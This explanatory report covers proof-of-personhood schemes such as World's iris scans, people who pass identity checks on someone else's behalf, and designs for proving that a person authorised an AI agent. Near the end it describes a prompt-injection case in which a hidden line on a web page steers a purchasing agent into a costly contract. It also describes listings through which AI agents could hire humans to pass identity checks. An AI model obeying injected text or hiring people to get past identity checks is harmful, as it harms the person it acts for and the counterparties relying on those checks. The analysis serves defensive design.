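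*Defining Security Limits in Biometrics* (Durbet, Grollemund and colleagues, 2025) is less optimistic about biometric databases in general. It finds that as databases grow, current systems face serious trouble with collisions, where two people's biometrics match. It compares the problem to the birthday puzzle, in which 23 people are enough for an even chance that two share a birthday, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of people.

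As a scheme enrols more people, a new applicant becomes more likely to be wrongly matched to a stranger and refused. Trying again may not help her, because her iris will still resemble the same stranger's. Growth doesn't make it easier for a cheat to get a second credential, because he only has to avoid matching his own earlier record. A large scheme therefore needs a good appeals process more than a small one does, and that process has to be hard to fool.

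### Privacy, exclusion and power

National Defense University points out in an analysis of World that an iris, unlike a leaked password, can't be replaced. A scheme that recognises people by their eyes when they return also has to store data derived from those eyes. For some time World compared iris codes on a server run by Tools for Humanity, the company that develops the system.

World responds by splitting up the codes. *Large-Scale MPC* (2024) describes a protocol for storing each iris code as several random-looking shares on different servers. Suppose part of a code is the number 7. The system could store it as 4, 9 and 4, because their sum, 17, ends in 7. No server can learn anything from its own share, but together they can calculate how far two codes differ without reassembling either one. The protocol was designed to handle tens of millions of codes and ten enrolments a second.

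Splitting iris data into shares held on separate servers is an improvement over a single database, but it protects people only as long as the servers' operators don't combine their shares. Users therefore have to trust that the operators are independent of each other. The system can still recognise an eye it has scanned before, as it is designed to do.

A scheme that honours deletion requests also cannot enforce a lifelong limit of one credential per person. If World erases everything derived from Maria's eyes at her request, it can no longer tell that she once enrolled. She could enrol again and receive a new secret, which would give her new pseudonyms everywhere. Even if World cancelled her old credential, a site that had banned her could not link her new pseudonym to the old one.

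Issuers of credentials based on identity documents face a milder version of the problem. Adler and colleagues suggest that an issuer record only which ID numbers have been used, not which credential each one produced. This protects the holder's privacy, but if she loses her phone, the issuer can't tell which credential to cancel. Short expiry dates help because the lost credential soon stops working and she can then get another.

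Every family of schemes also excludes some people. About 850 million people have no official identity document, according to World Bank figures cited by Adler and colleagues. Iris scans mainly exclude people who live far from an Orb, since nearly everyone has irises. Vouching is hardest for people who know few others, such as recent immigrants. The paper mainly recommends having several issuers with different methods, and using credentials for optional extras rather than basic access. Whether that works depends on what sites do. If most readers filter out accounts without a credential, people will need one to be heard, and a hostile government could silence critics by refusing to issue them one.

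The last objection is about who runs the scheme. *AI and Democracy's Digital Identity Crisis* (2023) criticised World because its founding team, developers and foundation controlled it, 25 percent of its tokens had gone to the core team and investors, and the design of the Orb wasn't fully open. Tools for Humanity has since published the hardware design. Its chief product officer, Tiago Sada, told Fortune that "everything is open source and auditable" (Nusca, 2026, *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'*). On its Spanish website, the company says only that much of the process and code is. Published designs also can't prove that the Orb in front of Maria follows them.

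Because the proofs are anonymous, an issuer could add a million keys to its list for people who don't exist, and a website couldn't tell their proofs from anyone else's. *BioBind* addresses part of this problem with a way to check that the scan, the new database entry and the credential all came from the same capture. That would make it harder to scan one person and give the credential to another. Somebody still has to check that the scanner captured a living eye.

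### World and the regulators

Data protection authorities have tested World's privacy claims more than anyone else has. By 2023, Kenya had banned World, at least temporarily, while the government investigated. Other governments also restricted it, and some later lifted their restrictions.

In March 2024, Spain's data protection authority, AEPD, ordered the company to stop collecting data and to block what it already held, for up to three months. AEPD's *The Agency orders a precautionary measure* (2024) mentions complaints that the company gave people too little information, collected data from minors and prevented people from withdrawing consent. Spain's National High Court upheld the order. According to Poland's data protection authority, UODO, the company then announced age checks and a way to delete iris codes, and promised to stop operating in Spain.

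In December 2024, Bavaria's data protection authority, the lead authority for World in the EU, ordered the company to offer a deletion procedure that complied with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The company said it would appeal.

Tools for Humanity wrote to the AEPD in January 2026 that it would reopen in Barcelona the following month. It listed the published hardware design, the splitting of iris codes, and a new arrangement that keeps users' biometric data on their phones. It also planned to reward people in Spain with discounts and subscriptions instead of tokens.

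AEPD responded on 13 February with a formal warning. Much of the dispute is about whether a system can establish that people are unique without identifying them. The company argued that it doesn't process the specially protected kind of biometric data, because its purpose isn't to identify people. AEPD's *Advertencia* (2026) replies that the GDPR's definition covers data that allow or confirm a person's unique identification, and that the company uses iris codes to check that a person is unique and hasn't registered before. For Maria's supplier, knowing that someone has registered before is very different from knowing that the person is Maria, but AEPD's reading suggests that the law may treat the two alike.

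AEPD also doubted that users control data they can reach only through the company's own app. It found that the company's risk assessments hadn't settled whether scanning irises was necessary and proportionate, which requires considering an alternative without biometrics. And it found no explanation in the privacy policy of the legal basis for processing biometric data.

The warning is neither a fine nor a finding that the company broke the law (PPC Land, 2026), but it does seem to have had an effect. On 16 February, the AEPD said data protection concerns had led to the postponement of the Spanish relaunch, according to MLex's *'Tools for Humanity' Spanish relaunch postponed due to privacy concerns, DPA says* (2026).

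## What if a real person passes the check for someone else, or for a machine?

Suppose Maria has never imported anything, and a stranger paid her 150 dollars to register the firm, open its bank account and hand over the login. His agent now writes to the supplier in her name. Maria would pass every check covered so far. Her face is live, her passport is genuine, and an iris scanner would correctly show that she hasn't enrolled before. More accurate software wouldn't help, because the results were correct for Maria and the stranger took over after she passed.

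In this case, Maria is a stand-in, a real person who passes a check for someone else or for a machine. The bank can't easily tell her from an honest customer who also passed the checks herself and then let an agent use her account. The honest customer gave the agent its job and can take it away, but the bank's file looks the same for both.

### People who sell or lend their identity

Banks have long dealt with money mules, people who let criminals move money through accounts in their own names. The Singapore Police Force's *38 persons arrested and nine persons investigated for suspected money mule activities* (2025) describes an operation against people who had allegedly sold or rented their payment accounts to criminal syndicates. Early investigations suggested that they had also handed over their cards and logins. The police found that one person was a romance scam victim who had opened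 an account on the scammers' instructions and lost about 300,000 Singapore dollars. An identity check at enrolment would not distinguish her from someone who sold an account willingly.

Other people sell the documents and face images that a fraudster needs to attempt the check himself. SC Media's *Know Your Customer-evading dark web operation uncovered* reports that iProov, a company that sells identity checks, found a large collection that the owners had knowingly sold. A good liveness check should reject an old image, but someone who will sell a picture of their face may also be willing to take a live selfie.

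World's iris-scan credentials, World IDs, have been on sale too. In 2023, Gizmodo relayed a Chinese outlet's report that people in China were buying iris data from people in Cambodia, Kenya and elsewhere for as little as 30 dollars. Biometric Update's *Worldcoin may have a biometric data black market problem* reports the company's reply that people were selling verified World IDs, not iris scans, and that it had detected several hundred cases of fraud. The distinction matters for the sellers' privacy, but in both cases a website that relies on the credential may be dealing with someone other than the person who was scanned.

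In August 2024, Singapore's police arrested five people over the trade. Three of them had allegedly recruited others to sign up and then taken over the accounts for cash, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Men And One Woman Arrested For Suspected Involvement* (2024). Officers seized more than 200 phones. The company told DL News that the suspects had no connection with it. In Thailand, a data protection official described a scheme that hired people to scan their irises for coins that others would use, according to Biometric Update's *Thailand shuts down World iris scanning operation, orders deletion of biometrics*. These cases are good evidence that the trade exists, but they don't show what share of World's 18 million credentials have changed hands.

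### What happened on Idena

The best measurements come from Idena, the network whose members prove they are human by solving puzzles at the same moment. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) analyzes its records from August 2019 to May 2022. Members had two minutes to solve six puzzles, had to return every one to three weeks, and earned tokens for taking part.

Idena's designers expected people to sell their accounts. The system locked up a fifth of each member's earnings, and anyone with the account's secret key could withdraw that money, which closed the account. A seller who kept a copy of the key could therefore take the money and close the account after the sale. The buyer also needed someone to solve the puzzles every few weeks. The researchers conclude that these measures discouraged sales.

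Operators responded by hiring people instead. In 2020, one Russian operator admitted to finding more than 500 people who would solve the puzzles for payment in local currency. Some operators gave their workers modified software that hid the secret key, so the workers may not have known they had an account to lose. The median reward was $14 a round, for at most half an hour's work. An operator who paid a Russian worker the median local wage for a full hour, about $2.18, could keep nearly $12 of that.

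By May 2022, 23 operators controlled at least 40 percent of Idena's accounts and the distribution of about 48 percent of its rewards. Three of them controlled 19 percent of the accounts. The researchers inferred shared control from accounts that acted simultaneously or in sequence and sent their money to the same place. The 31 largest groups of accounts all showed these signs. Researchers Nikulin and Berman hold Idena's tokens, and Nikulin founded Idena, so they had little reason to exaggerate a result this damaging.

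The records can't show how many of these people were exploited. Some members may have understood the arrangement and gladly paid an operator to run the software for them, which would produce the same pattern of transactions. Ohlhaver and colleagues could tell such cases from exploitation only with outside evidence, such as private messages or, in one case, pictures of children taking part for an Egyptian operator.

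### Hired fronts for remote workers

The stakes are higher when employers check identity. In November 2025, the US Justice Department announced guilty pleas from three Americans who had lent their identities to IT workers overseas. The case was one of several about jobs that raised money for North Korea. The three kept the employers' laptops at home and installed remote-access software so that the workers seemed to be in the United States. They also helped the workers get through vetting, and two took drug tests for them.

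The scheme brought in about $1.28 million in salaries. One of the Americans, a serving soldier, received at least $51,397, and the other two received at least $4,500 and $3,450. These payments add up to roughly 5 percent of the salaries.

Many related schemes used stolen identities, whose owners may find out and complain, but someone who has lent their identity has good reason to keep quiet.

### When the client is an AI agent

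All these clients had to find their stand-ins, and software can now do some of that work. RentAHuman, a marketplace where AI agents can hire people, opened on 1 February 2026. Once a developer connects an agent to the site, the agent can search for workers by location and price or advertise a task. The site holds the payment until the worker sends proof, usually a photo. *RentAHuman*, the company's profile on the website of its investor Y Combinator, lists tasks such as recording household chores to train robots and picking up supplies, but does not list passing identity checks.

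The number of sign-ups is a poor measure of how much the site is used. In *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*, Becher (2026) reported more than 590,000 registered workers in March but only 11,300 tasks. A co-founder said about 5,500 jobs had been completed. A Wired journalist who offered to work for $5 an hour called the experience "fruitless". RentAHuman's own count of profiles has since grown to more than 787,000 (*Hire humans for any task*).

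Even the number of tasks may be misleading. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) reports 303 public listings on 20 February. These offered 12,049 places for workers, exactly the number the homepage gave as its total of tasks. The paper gives conflicting figures for how many places were filled, but its breakdown by channel puts the share at 0.8 percent.

Some of the listings were for stand-ins, or something close to it. Eight were for creating accounts in bulk, including one that offered 150 dollars for each verified account on a financial platform and drew 35 applications. Four were for posing as another person at work. Five offered 3 to 5 dollars for signing up to a financial or cryptocurrency service through a referral link and completing its KYC check. The clients behind those five may have wanted only the referral bonus and left the account with the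 worker.

These listings are advertisements, and there is no public evidence that a worker from the site has passed an identity check for an agent. It is unclear how many of the clients were agents. About a third of the listings arrived through channels meant for software, but a person can use those too. The site labelled 300 of the 303 clients "human", including every one that used a software channel, so a worker couldn't rely on the label to tell whether a client was an agent.

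A later study, *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026), examined 779 tasks from late May, nearly all on RentAHuman. It found that 31 percent asked for proof of identity and 24 percent for proof involving an account. These figures don't show how many tasks asked workers to pass a check for another person or a machine, because the study counted all the proof a listing required, including workers proving their own identity to the client.

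### When a stand-in is worth the money

Let *V* be what a passed check is worth to the client, *F* the stand-in's fee, *p* the chance that the client is caught and *L* what being caught would cost him. Hiring a stand-in pays when

*V* > *F* + *p* × *L*.

Each fee in the table is the top of the price range that Mehta and Deshkumar found. They found no price for a free trial or a social-media account, so the table uses the price of the nearest service for those. The values are assumptions.

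| What the client wants | Nearest advertised service | Fee | Assumed value | Penalty needed if 1 client in 100 is caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A second free trial | Sign-up with a KYC check | $5 | $20 | $1,500 |
| A social-media account | New email account with a phone number | $15 | $50 | $3,500 |
| A bank account | Verified financial account | $150 | $2,000 | $185,000 |

No court will fine anyone 1,500 dollars for taking a second free trial, so only the fee can deter people. If the trial were worth only 4 dollars, nobody would pay 5 to get it. Maria's supplier can therefore discourage this by keeping its free samples cheap. For a bank account, the law can punish people. US courts have given people who ran such schemes for remote workers prison sentences of five years (Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in 'Laptop Farm' Scheme*), eight and a half years (The Record) and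 nine years (Justice Department). Most people would give up far more than 185,000 dollars to avoid nine years in prison. But this deters only clients whom the police can reach. For an operator in North Korea, *p* is close to zero, and paying stand-ins 5 percent of the salaries leaves a large profit.

Advertised fees are only a rough guide to the cost of hiring a stand-in. Few of the advertised places were filled, so the real price may be higher, and the client also risks paying a stand-in who keeps the account. But a credential that many sites accept is worth more than any single account. Renting a World ID for 30 dollars would make sense to get ten 20-dollar trials, but not one.

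Stand-ins also weigh their fee against the risk of punishment. A fee of 150 dollars covers a 1.5 percent chance of a 10,000-dollar penalty. If stand-ins thought the chance was 20 percent, they would want at least 2,000 dollars, which is all the account is worth to the client. Punishing stand-ins can therefore deter clients whom no court can reach, but only if stand-ins know about the risk.

### What the remedies cost people who delegate openly

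World uses Face Auth to counter the trade in its credentials by comparing a new selfie with the image from enrolment. Haig's *Worldcoin Pilots ‘Face Auth’ Account Verification To Prevent Fraud* describes it as a response to sales and thefts. World's 2026 redesign also lets a service confirm that the same person is present throughout a session, according to Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise scale authentication*. Repeated matching makes a one-off sale nearly worthless, because the buyer fails the next check. A stand-in can still come back for each check, as Idena's workers did every few weeks, but this raises the fee. At 5 dollars a selfie, a weekly check would add 260 dollars a year, enough to protect the social-media account in the table but not the bank account.

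For the honest Maria, a weekly selfie is a small nuisance, but a selfie for every payment would defeat the purpose of having an agent. Daily checks would also wrongly reject her three or four times a year if the software failed to match the right person 1 percent of the time, the most NIST allows. Each time, her agent might have to stop work until she resolved the error.

If each person is limited to one account, a client who wants a hundred accounts has to pay a hundred people. At 15 dollars each, the total of 1,500 dollars would deter some spammers but not a serious fraudster. The limit is awkward for Maria if she has one agent for purchasing and another for bookkeeping, because they would have to share her account and it would be hard to tell which agent had done what. A service could instead let her register several agents and cap their combined use.

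Idena tried to limit operators. From March 2021, members could openly delegate their accounts to a group, but each group got only one vote. By May 2022, groups of more than 15 accounts held 61 percent of the accounts and about 2.4 percent of the votes. This kept the big operators from dominating votes, but it also took the vote away from honest members who had joined a group to avoid running the software themselves, and it gave the group's operator the power to close their accounts.

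Holding stand-ins liable works better for bank accounts than for anonymous credentials, because the bank has a name on file. Singapore's police warn that people who let others use their World accounts will be liable for any misuse. A rule that broad could punish the honest Maria, who has also let something else use her account, and the victim of the romance scam. Some stand-ins may not know what they are helping with. JURIST's commentary *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* warns that an agent could split a harmful job into small errands for different workers, none of whom would see the whole job. Criminal liability usually requires intent, knowledge or recklessness, so prosecutors would struggle to convict those workers.

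The last remedy is to let the enrolled person take an account back at any time, for example by returning for another scan. Buyers will then pay less or refuse to buy, because the seller could reclaim the account. Recovery does little against rental, because a stand-in who is still earning money has no reason to take the account back. It can also hurt an honest user like Maria. If she recovers her account after losing her phone, the new keys may cut off her agent in the middle of an order. A fraudster who can fool the recovery check can also take her account.

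Much of this burden arises because Maria's agent uses her own account, which makes her look like someone who has rented it out. If the agent had a separate credential that openly recorded whom it worked for, a service could let it act at night without checking her face, and still check when something changed the account itself. That would help the honest Maria a great deal, but it wouldn't expose the hired Maria, because she could sign a credential for the stranger's agent as easily as she opened his bank account.

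## How can an agent show that a person authorised it?

If Maria's agent logs in with her password, it can't show the supplier that she authorised it, because the supplier's website records anyone who enters her password as Maria. The password also lets the agent do everything Maria can do on the site, including changing the delivery address, and she can't attach a spending limit to it. To stop the agent, she would have to change the password, which also locks out everyone else in the firm who uses it.

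To authorise someone on paper, Maria would sign a power of attorney. The Decentralized Identity Foundation (DIF) compares its delegation credential to a notarised power of attorney, with the agent as the attorney. Such a document is most useful between strangers, because a supplier that has never dealt with the agent can't have registered it or agreed a password with it.

### What goes into the grant

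*Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration* (Saavedra Martinez, 2026) proposes keeping the record that a person has authorised an agent separate from that person's identity credential. In most identity systems, someone issues a credential, someone holds it and someone verifies it. Delegation adds a delegate, in this case the agent, who acts for the holder. Because the records are separate, the person can cancel the agent's powers without cancelling their own identity credential.

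A useful grant needs at least these parts.

| Part | In Maria's grant | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | Maria, for her firm | The supplier doesn't know whom to hold to the deal |
| Agent | The agent's public key | Anyone who copies the grant can use it |
| Powers | Find suppliers and sign supply contracts | The agent could also sell the firm's van |
| Limits | 20,000 euros in total, contracts of up to one year | One bad decision could empty the account |
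| Expiry | 30 days from now | A forgotten agent keeps its powers |
| Where to check for revocation | A web address | Maria can't cancel early |
| Signature | Made with Maria's private key | The agent could have written the grant itself |

The agent has its own pair of keys, and Maria's grant contains only the public one. When the agent contacts the supplier, the supplier sends it a random number to sign. A thief who has copied the grant but not the agent's private key can't produce that signature.

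### Maria's grant on its way to the supplier

Agents often pass parts of a job to other agents. Suppose Maria's purchasing agent has found the supplier and hands the paperwork to a contract agent run by another company. The purchasing agent signs a second grant with its own key, and the contract agent sends the supplier both grants with the signed contract.

| | Maria's grant | The purchasing agent's grant |
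|---|---|---|
| Signing key | Maria's | The purchasing agent's |
| Recipient | The purchasing agent | The contract agent |
| Powers | Sign supply contracts | Sign one contract with this supplier |
| Money | 20,000 euros | 18,000 euros |
| Contract length | Up to one year | Up to one year |
| Expiry | In 30 days | In two days |
| May pass powers on | Once | No |

Specialists call this narrowing *attenuation*. If *P*₁ is the set of acts that Maria allowed and *P*₂ is the set in the purchasing agent's grant, the contract agent may do only the acts in both sets, *P*₁ ∩ *P*₂. Further grants can shrink this set but never enlarge it.

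*AGENTCAP* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do while they run, checks such a chain from the most recent grant back to the original one. Following that order, the supplier's software would do this:

1. It checks that the contract agent signed both the contract and the supplier's random number, using the key in the purchasing agent's grant.
2. It compares the contract with that grant. The supplier is the right one, the price is no more than 18,000 euros, and the contract runs for no more than a year.
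3. It verifies the signature on the purchasing agent's grant, using the public key in Maria's grant.
4. It checks that the purchasing agent passed on no more than it had. Here 18,000 is less than 20,000, two days is less than 30, and Maria allowed one hand-over.
5. It verifies the signature on Maria's grant with her public key.
6. It makes sure that neither grant has expired, and asks whether anyone has revoked them.
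7. It checks that the public key really is Maria's, and that Maria may sign for the firm.

If any check fails, the supplier should refuse the contract. Under *AGENTCAP*, a grant that tries to widen its powers is invalid as a whole, so a grant for 25,000 euros under a 20,000-euro limit doesn't authorise even 20,000. The software repeats every check each time, because a previously valid chain may contain a grant that Maria has since revoked.

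The last check is the hardest because it requires evidence from outside the chain. In *AGENTCAP*, the original signature comes from a policy engine, a program that decides what agents may do. A chain can therefore pass every cryptographic test and still lead back to a program rather than a person. Maria's supplier needs a certificate that ties the key to her, and a company register or similar source that shows she has the authority to bind the firm.

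Software can easily compare two grants when the limits are numbers and dates, but it has more difficulty deciding whether "seasonal packaging" falls within "ordinary supplies". *Overlaying Governance* (2026), which treats delegation as a contract between a person and an agent, says that narrowing requires an agreed way to rank one set of powers as smaller than another, and leaves that ranking to each field. Until importers agree on a ranking, Maria is better off with a list of products and a maximum price than with a description.

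The chain also doesn't limit total spending. Suppose the purchasing agent hires five contract agents and lets each spend up to 18,000 euros. Every grant is narrower than Maria's, and each of the five suppliers finds a valid chain, but together the agents could commit her to 90,000 euros when she allowed 20,000. To prevent this, somebody has to keep a running total. The protocol in *Provable Authority* reserves the amount against both the per-transaction limit and the overall limit, then issues a single-use credential. This would stop the second contract, but every supplier would depend on the same up-to-date record.

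Checking the signatures takes very little time. *AIP* (2026), which describes another chained design, measured 0.049 milliseconds to verify a compact token in one programming language and 0.189 in another. Each hand-over added 340 to 380 bytes. The software also rejected all 600 attacks in its developers' tests, which is a good sign for the code but little evidence of how it would handle attacks outside the six categories the developers chose.

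It also matters who signs each link. In some delegation records, only the agent receiving the job signs the statement of who gave it. A thief with the contract agent's key could then forge a link to a firm that never hired that agent. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) compares three ways of recording links between agents run by different organisations, and only the one that also required the delegating side's signature resisted this attack. In Maria's example, the purchasing agent signs the grant, so a thief would need that agent's key as well.

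### Adding the agent to existing logins

Current designs differ mainly in where the chain of authorisation begins and who keeps the records. *Position*, a 2025 machine-learning conference paper by South, Marro and colleagues, starts from the logins people already have. It extends OAuth 2.0, the standard that lets a calendar app read someone's calendar without receiving their password, and OpenID Connect, which adds information about who logged in.

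An earlier version, *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), says the other side should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that this person gave it the permissions it needs. If the agent only logs in with that person's password, the other side cannot verify any of these things.

The design uses three tokens, which are small signed files. The first is the ID token that Maria's login provider already issues when she signs in, used unchanged, according to Aktagon's *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2026). The second identifies the agent. The third, a delegation token, links the other two and records what the agent may do and for how long.

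Software would turn Maria's plain-language instructions into these permissions. If she writes "sort out packaging for the spring, nothing extravagant", the software has to choose a spending limit. If it chooses 50,000 euros and she signs without reading it, every later check will enforce the wrong limit. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* similarly notes that a model may choose the initial permissions, and that cryptography only stops later agents from adding to them. South and colleagues want the rules to be readable and auditable, so Maria could correct the figure, but only if somebody shows it to her before she signs.

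Part of the technology for this already exists. OAuth Token Exchange, an extension published in 2020, lets an agent swap one token for another that names both the person and the agent. *On-behalf-of identity at machine speed*, from Oleria, a company that sells identity software, explains that the "sub" field holds the person, here Maria, and the "act" field holds the agent doing the work. If the purchasing agent brings in the contract agent, one "act" field goes inside another. Maria's own token can also contain a "may_act" field listing the agents that may act for her, and the login server then refuses requests from any other agent.

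This would suit a large company whose staff, agents and services all use one login server. It suits Maria and her supplier less well, because the supplier has to trust her login provider, which must be reachable whenever an agent needs a new token. *AIP* also objects that OAuth tokens keep no chain of delegation and that an agent can't narrow its own token before passing it on. The nested "act" fields partly address the first objection, but an agent still has to ask the server for a narrower token.

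### A record that travels with the job

Dalugoda (2026), in *HDP*, proposes the opposite arrangement, in which everything the recipient needs travels with the job. The HDP (Human Delegation Provenance) token contains Maria's identifier, her instruction in ordinary language, limits such as which tools the agents may use, an expiry time, and a number for the session in which she gave the instruction. The issuer signs all of this, and each agent then adds an entry to a list that starts out empty.

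Each entry has a signature that covers the original signature, all earlier entries and the new one:

signature *n* = Sign(original signature, entry 1, …, entry *n*)

If the contract agent alters the purchasing agent's entry, that entry's signature and every later one fail. The recipient checks the version, the expiry time, the original signature, the numbering of the entries, each entry's signature, the number of hand-overs and the session. There is also a place for a proof-of-personhood credential, which the recipient can optionally check.

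The recipient can verify a token without contacting anyone, using only the issuer's public key, the session number and a clock. Dalugoda estimates that verifying a token with ten entries takes under two milliseconds. But the recipient can't tell from this check whether Maria has changed her mind. HDP instead relies on tokens expiring soon, after 24 hours by default, so a token might still work for hours after she wants to withdraw it. An unfamiliar supplier would also have to learn the session number from somebody it trusts, because the issuer and the agent's software agree on it beforehand.

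The chain of signatures doesn't expose the removal of its last entry, although Dalugoda says that it exposes the removal of any entry. If the contract agent deletes its own entry, the token it forwards is identical to the one it received, and every signature on it is valid. The supplier would conclude that the purchasing agent had sent the contract.

In version 0.1, every entry is signed with the issuer's key. A valid entry is therefore evidence that someone with that key recorded the hand-over, but not that the named agent took part. Every agent would also need a copy of the key or access to a service that holds it, and any agent with a copy could forge the others' entries. Dalugoda plans separate keys for agents in the next version.

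HDP also records limits without enforcing them. If Maria's instruction was to buy boxes and the contract agent orders a forklift, all seven checks can still succeed. The supplier, or software acting for it, has to compare the order with the instruction to catch the error. HDP is more useful for working out afterwards who passed what to whom than for stopping a bad order.

### Counting the people behind a crowd of agents

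AgentKit, from the iris-scanning project World, lets an agent show that a unique human stands behind it, according to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*. It does not include a list of what the agent may do. World released a test version in March 2026. AgentKit works with x402, a system developed by Coinbase and Cloudflare that lets software pay for web services.

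Maria first needs a World ID from an iris scan. She then registers the agent's wallet, a pair of keys that can also hold digital money, in a public register called AgentBook. She does this once, according to the integration guide from Browserbase, which runs web browsers for agents. From then on, the agent signs a message before each session. AgentLair (2026), an email service for agents, explains that the site verifies the signature, looks up the wallet in AgentBook and finds an anonymous number, rather than a name, for the person who registered it.

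Maria's purchasing agent and bookkeeping agent lead to the same number, so a site can count them together. The search service Exa offers each verified person 100 free requests a month across all their agents, after which the agents have to pay, according to its *What is AgentKit?*. Somebody who starts a thousand agents still gets 100 free requests, whereas an allowance for each agent would have given them 100,000. AgentLair gives each person three free emails and then charges one US cent for each. Renting a World ID for 30 dollars would save only three cents, so stand-ins aren't much of a threat to an offer that small.

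Maria loses some privacy because of the shared number. A World ID normally gives her a different pseudonym on each site, but every site that uses AgentKit checks the same register. Two sites could presumably compare numbers and work out that the agents visiting them belong to the same person.

AgentKit provides little of what the supplier needs for the 18,000 euro contract. It is good evidence that a unique person once registered this wallet, but it doesn't show her name, her firm, the agent's spending limit or what she wanted the agent to do. AgentLair says its server gets confirmation that a human "authorized this agent", but she authorised it only in the sense that she registered it. If Maria sold the wallet's private key the next day, the buyer's agent would count as Maria's.

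World has since made AgentKit easier to use. Unchained's *World expands AgentKit* reports that individuals can connect coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, by generating an API key and linking the agent to it. An API key works like a long password for software. Maria can give the agent a key without sharing her main login, but anyone who copies the key may also be able to use it.

### Putting a verified person at the start of the chain

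Zagarella (2026) points out in *Verified Human Root Attestation for Agent Delegation Chains and Audit Records* that a chain of signatures normally traces back to a key, an account or a piece of software. People share and lose keys, and administrators can take over accounts, so none of these shows which person granted the powers. Zagarella proposes starting the chain with a signed statement that a living, identified person went through a biometric check at the time of the grant.

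This is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Zagarella, of the company Violet Shores, posted this version on 24 August 2026, and it expires on 25 February 2027. It is not a standard and is intended only for the IETF's "informational" category, but it is still the most precise account available of what a counterparty would have to check to trace an agent back to a person.

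The statement, or attestation, contains the following fields.

| Field | What it would hold for Maria |
|---|---|
| Subject | A reference to her identity credential, but not the credential itself |
| Liveness | When the check took place, what kind it was and how reliable the issuer rates it |
| Issuance nonce | A unique number for the event at which she issued the grant |
| Freshness | How close in time the check had to be to that event |
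| Quorum (optional) | How many people had to take part, with a separate signed statement for each |
| Revocation | Where to find out whether the attestation is still valid |
| Issuer and signature | Who vouches for all this |

The attestation contains no face image or other biometric data. The supplier learns that an identified person is behind the chain but not who she is, and only an authorised party can obtain her name. This protects Maria, but a supplier that wants to sign a contract with her would also need her identity credential, which gives her name, and a way to check that the credential and the attestation refer to the same person.

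The nonce prevents an attestation from being reused. Suppose Maria scans her face on Monday to let an agent buy office paper. Without the nonce, someone could attach that attestation to Tuesday's grant for 20,000 euros. The nonce ties the attestation to Monday's event, so a verifier must reject it for any other.

The protection may be weaker than it seems, because no field contains a hash of the grant. A thief with Maria's signing key could write a much wider grant and copy Monday's number into it. A supplier that had never seen the original would find a matching number and a valid signature. The issuer could prevent this by calculating the number from the text of the grant, but the draft doesn't require that. The draft also doesn't require anyone to show Maria the powers she is granting before her scan, so she might think she was only logging in.

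Freshness measures the time between the check and the grant, not between the check and the agent's latest act. If the limit is five minutes and Maria's scan took place two minutes before she issued the grant, the attestation still meets the limit nine months later. A supplier that wants to know whether she is still paying attention at that point needs some form of renewal.

The quorum field suits a firm where two directors must agree to large contracts. For "two of three", two of the named people must each pass a check, and each check must produce its own signed statement with the same nonce. The draft forbids counting one person twice or using a single capture system to produce more than one of the statements. A stranger who has hired Maria as a stand-in would also have to hire a second director.

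Every later grant in the chain must preserve a link to the attestation, and the signatures must cover it so that no agent can remove it. A verifier then has five duties:

1. Find the attestation to which the chain refers.
2. Verify its signature and match its nonce to the event that started the chain.
3. Check its freshness and, if it has a quorum, that enough people took part.
4. Check that nobody has revoked it.
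5. Reject the act if the attestation is missing, impossible to find, invalid, stale, revoked or short of the required number of people.

Engineers call the last rule failing closed. If the revocation server is down when the contract arrives, the supplier has to turn the customer away, even if she is genuine. Otherwise, an attacker could get past the check by blocking the server.

These duties apply only to chains presented as starting with a verified person. The draft doesn't cover other chains, so a thief with Maria's key could start a new one without an attestation. The supplier therefore has to decide beforehand to accept contracts only from chains that have an attestation.

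Maria might also give a grant directly to the agent that signs the contract. There are then no intermediate grants to check, but the draft warns verifiers not to be reassured by this. Proof of her authorisation depends entirely on the one event at which she issued the grant, and on whether the grant is still valid.

If Maria revokes the attestation, every power derived from it ends, even if no agent in the chain has lost its key. The draft also suggests logging a reference to the attestation, its hash and its status at the time of each act. Someone investigating the contract two years later could then confirm that the attestation was valid at the time, even if Maria had since revoked it.

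Zagarella leaves the quality of the biometric check to outside certification programmes. An attestation would have the same fields whether the supplier's software accepts one mask in seven or one in sixty, and the liveness field would hold only the supplier's own rating. The scheme therefore leaves the error rates of liveness checks to the supplier and does not reveal them. A hired stand-in would also satisfy every field.

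### Valid credentials behind the wrong act

A thief with a stolen key can produce the same signatures as its owner. Dalugoda excludes theft of the issuer's key from the attacks that HDP is meant to stop, because no protocol can distinguish the thief from the owner. The grant's limits reduce the damage. A thief with the purchasing agent's key can sign supply contracts for up to 20,000 euros until the grant expires or Maria revokes it, whereas a thief with her banking password might take all her money. But if nobody keeps a running total, the thief can sign a 20,000-euro contract with each of ten suppliers and commit her to 200,000 euros.

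An attacker may not need a key. Language models process instructions and ordinary information as the same kind of text, so an agent can mistake a sentence on a web page for an instruction. Exploiting this is called prompt injection. Suppose a rival supplier hides a line on its product page telling purchasing agents to choose the most expensive boxes. Maria's agent follows the instruction and signs a contract for 19,500 euros. Every check passes because the agent signed with its own key, the grant is genuine and the price is below the limit, but Maria would never have agreed to the deal.

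HDP would expose an agent that acted without adding an entry. But Dalugoda concedes that a misled agent can add a genuine entry that falsely describes what it is doing. Keeping the keys away from the agent helps. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes systems in which a separate program holds the credentials and checks each request against the grant before carrying it out. A misled agent could still ask for the expensive boxes, but it couldn't give away the key.

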